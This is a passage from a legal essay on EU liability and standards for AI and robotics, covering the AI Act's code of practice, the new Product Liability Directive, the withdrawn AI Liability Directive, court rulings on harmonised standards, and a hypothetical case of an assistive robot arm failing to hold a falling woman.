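The AI Act provides for a code of practice for general-purpose models until harmonised standards exist, and none existed when developers' obligations began to apply in August 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for developers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is only for those whose models could cause harm on a very large scale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

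A developer can show that it meets its obligations by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but signing the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, as the July 2026 amendments confirm. The Commission can ask a signatory whether it did what the code describes, while a company that did not sign has to propose another method and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

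The code gives developers no protection when a model injures someone. A signatory's failure to run a promised evaluation could even help the claimant, as breaches of other safety policies can. But the safety chapter lets each developer define the levels of risk it will accept, so Choi's objection to NIST's framework largely applies here too.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Compensation depends on other laws. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, as its 1985 predecessor did. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers those sold earlier.

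The directive also counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. Under the directive, a chatbot provider can be liable in the same way as a robot maker. Compensation covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim, and only for these kinds of damage, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive after an attack by somebody else's AI agents.

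A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including:

- the needs of the people for whom the maker intended the product;
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale;
- relevant product safety requirements;
- when the product left the manufacturer's control.

Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, whether or not it sends any. Its control therefore lasts much longer than it did for products without software, such as toasters. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. American courts have not decided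 which date matters when a manufacturer changes a product after selling it. The directive mostly answers that question for software. Its answer makes sense for learned systems because the manufacturer can change a robot's behaviour overnight.

An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that she can understand. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is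 likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Why conformity does not clear the maker

The directive's presumptions do not include one that a product is safe if it conforms to a standard. A court can still take conformity into account.

| What the maker did | Effect on selling the product | Effect on a compensation claim |
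|---|---|---|
| Followed a cited standard | Authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers | The court may consider it, with no presumption of safety |
| Met the requirements in another way | Lawful, but the maker must show how | No presumption of a defect |
| Broke a mandatory safety requirement | Authorities can require changes or stop sales | The court presumes a defect if the requirement addressed that risk |
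| Followed a law that made the defect unavoidable | Lawful | The maker has a complete defence |

The defence in the last row is much narrower than a general compliance defence, because the maker must prove that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. A robot maker would have to show that a law required the arm to let go. A voluntary standard is unlikely to qualify, because the maker was free to choose a safer design.

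A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in its control. In 1997 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the test for a similar defence in the old directive is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not the usual practice in the industry. Hand took much the same view of the tugs, although he was judging the owner's care. A standard could help a claimant by showing that engineers already knew about a danger. It would help the manufacturer less, because the committee that wrote it may have missed something that researchers had published.

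Member states cannot add their own safe harbour to these rules. Apart from a few listed exceptions, the directive forbids national laws that give more or less protection than it does, so a government could not copy Utah's presumption in favour of compliant products.

This asymmetry resembles the American rules on safety statutes, and it is sensible. A manufacturer needs to know before launch whether it may sell a product and can use a standard to find out, while a court deciding a later claim knows how the product failed.

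Many mandatory requirements are as vague as the general duty of safety, which weakens the presumption. Under the Machinery Regulation, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. To show that the robot broke this rule, the woman would have to prove that letting go was an error, which would already be most of her case without the presumption. A precise rule, such as one requiring the robot to hold on for a second after a foot moves, would help her far more. Manufacturers on standards committees may also notice that precise rules help claimants, but they have less to fear from a precise standard than from a precise law, because breaking a voluntary standard does not by itself trigger the presumption.

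### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Product Liability Directive does not change national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover fault-based claims. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The proposal would have left reasonable care undefined, but it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a breach of the duty of care if the defendant refused. It would also have made causation easier to prove. Suppose a claimant showed that a developer had carelessly used poor training data, that this had probably influenced the system's output, and that the output had caused her injury. The court would then have presumed that the carelessness caused the output unless the developer proved otherwise.

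To use this presumption against the provider of a high-risk system, a claimant would have had to show that the provider had breached certain requirements in the AI Act. Standards would therefore have affected negligence law indirectly, because a provider that followed the cited standards would have started with a presumption that it met those requirements, making fault harder to establish. Withdrawing the proposal removed some help for claimants, but it also removed one way that standards committees might have come close to defining reasonable care. National courts still decide what careful developers do, and courts in the 27 member states may give different answers.

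### Who may read a standard, and who may challenge it

If standards have legal effects, the people they affect should presumably be able to read them, but for a long time most people had to buy them. The Court of Justice has dealt with the status of harmonised standards in two important cases.

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) began when the floors and walls of a Dublin youth centre cracked because the crushed stone under them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder, James Elliott, spent more than €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier for breach of contract. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what legal effect the standard had.

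The judges held that they could interpret the standard because it formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. They also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law. The presumption existed to help products circulate within the EU. The case concerned a contract and an older law on construction products, but its reasoning supports the same distinction between the rules for selling a product and liability for the harm it causes.

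If harmonised standards are part of EU law, charging people to read them is hard to justify. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, most of them about toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the groups. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people may need to read a standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

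The ruling threatens the income of bodies that sell standards, although it did not abolish copyright in them. ISO and IEC have since gone to the EU's General Court over the Commission's release of standards based on their texts. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) lists the ruling among the threats to the AI Act's presumption of conformity. Committees often save years of work by adapting international standards, and they could lose that option if ISO and IEC became unwilling to let the EU cite their material.

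A claimant who gets a cited standard free might still have to pay for other documents she needs to understand it. The draft second edition of ISO 13482, for example, depends on other documents, including Part 1 of IEC 61508. The judgment did not settle whether the public interest extends to such documents.

It is hard for an individual to challenge a standard. A national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret it, as the Irish court did. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation. But a person who wants to sue in the EU courts has to show that the citation directly affects her own legal position. Few people could show that before an accident, and after one it is usually simpler to sue the manufacturer.

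Who takes part in the drafting therefore matters more. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But national standards bodies cast the votes, and companies can afford to send more people to more meetings. The Ombudsman's inquiry examined how open and inclusive AI standard-setting is. The Commission provides some public control by reviewing standards before citing them, but it compares a draft with the Act's broad wording and cannot easily supply knowledge the committee lacked.

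### The robot under both sets of rules

Suppose the maker sells the woman her robot in Germany in March 2027 and sends out retrained weights in May, and she falls in June. Suppose also that by then the Commission has cited the second edition of ISO 13482 under the Machinery Regulation.

To sell the robot, the maker carries out a risk assessment, follows the standard and declares that the machine conforms. The presumption of conformity works well for the force limiter, but the standard has little more than a general clause on autonomous decisions to cover the assistance policy. If the Commission has accepted that clause as covering the rule on control systems, the policy is also presumed to conform, even though nobody has specified how many slips to test. If fixed weights are not "self-evolving", no outside body has to examine the policy before the robot reaches her living room.

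After the fall, her lawyer can rely on the Product Liability Directive. The maker intended the arm for users like her, an unsteady 85-year-old, and she is entitled to expect it to hold on while her foot is sliding. Once the lawyer has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to produce the test results, the weights from May and the 40 reports of sliding slippers.

She might also argue that the arm obviously malfunctioned. The maker would reply that the policy worked as it had in training and that a slipper sliding is not part of ordinary use. The second point is weak because people slip often enough for any careful designer to foresee it. If the judge is still unsure, the claimant's expert could rerun that evening's sensor readings and show that a defect is at least likely.

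The declaration of conformity, the maker's strongest document, would not create a presumption in the maker's favour. The maker also could not avoid responsibility for the May update by arguing that it came after the sale, since the maker sent it. With 40 reports on file, the maker could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the problem. Its best defence would be to show that she would have fallen anyway, because the arm had already held on for as long as holding could help.

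She could also sue in negligence, and a German court would probably treat the standard as a minimum. But if she can already prove a defect, she would gain little by proving that the maker was careless. So the court might compensate her without deciding what reasonable care required.

Her lawyer should still act quickly, because the data may be gone before her time to sue runs out. She generally has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires decision data from certain safety systems to remain available for only one year, and only so that authorities can check conformity. If the policy falls outside that rule, the maker may never have had to record the forces on the arm.
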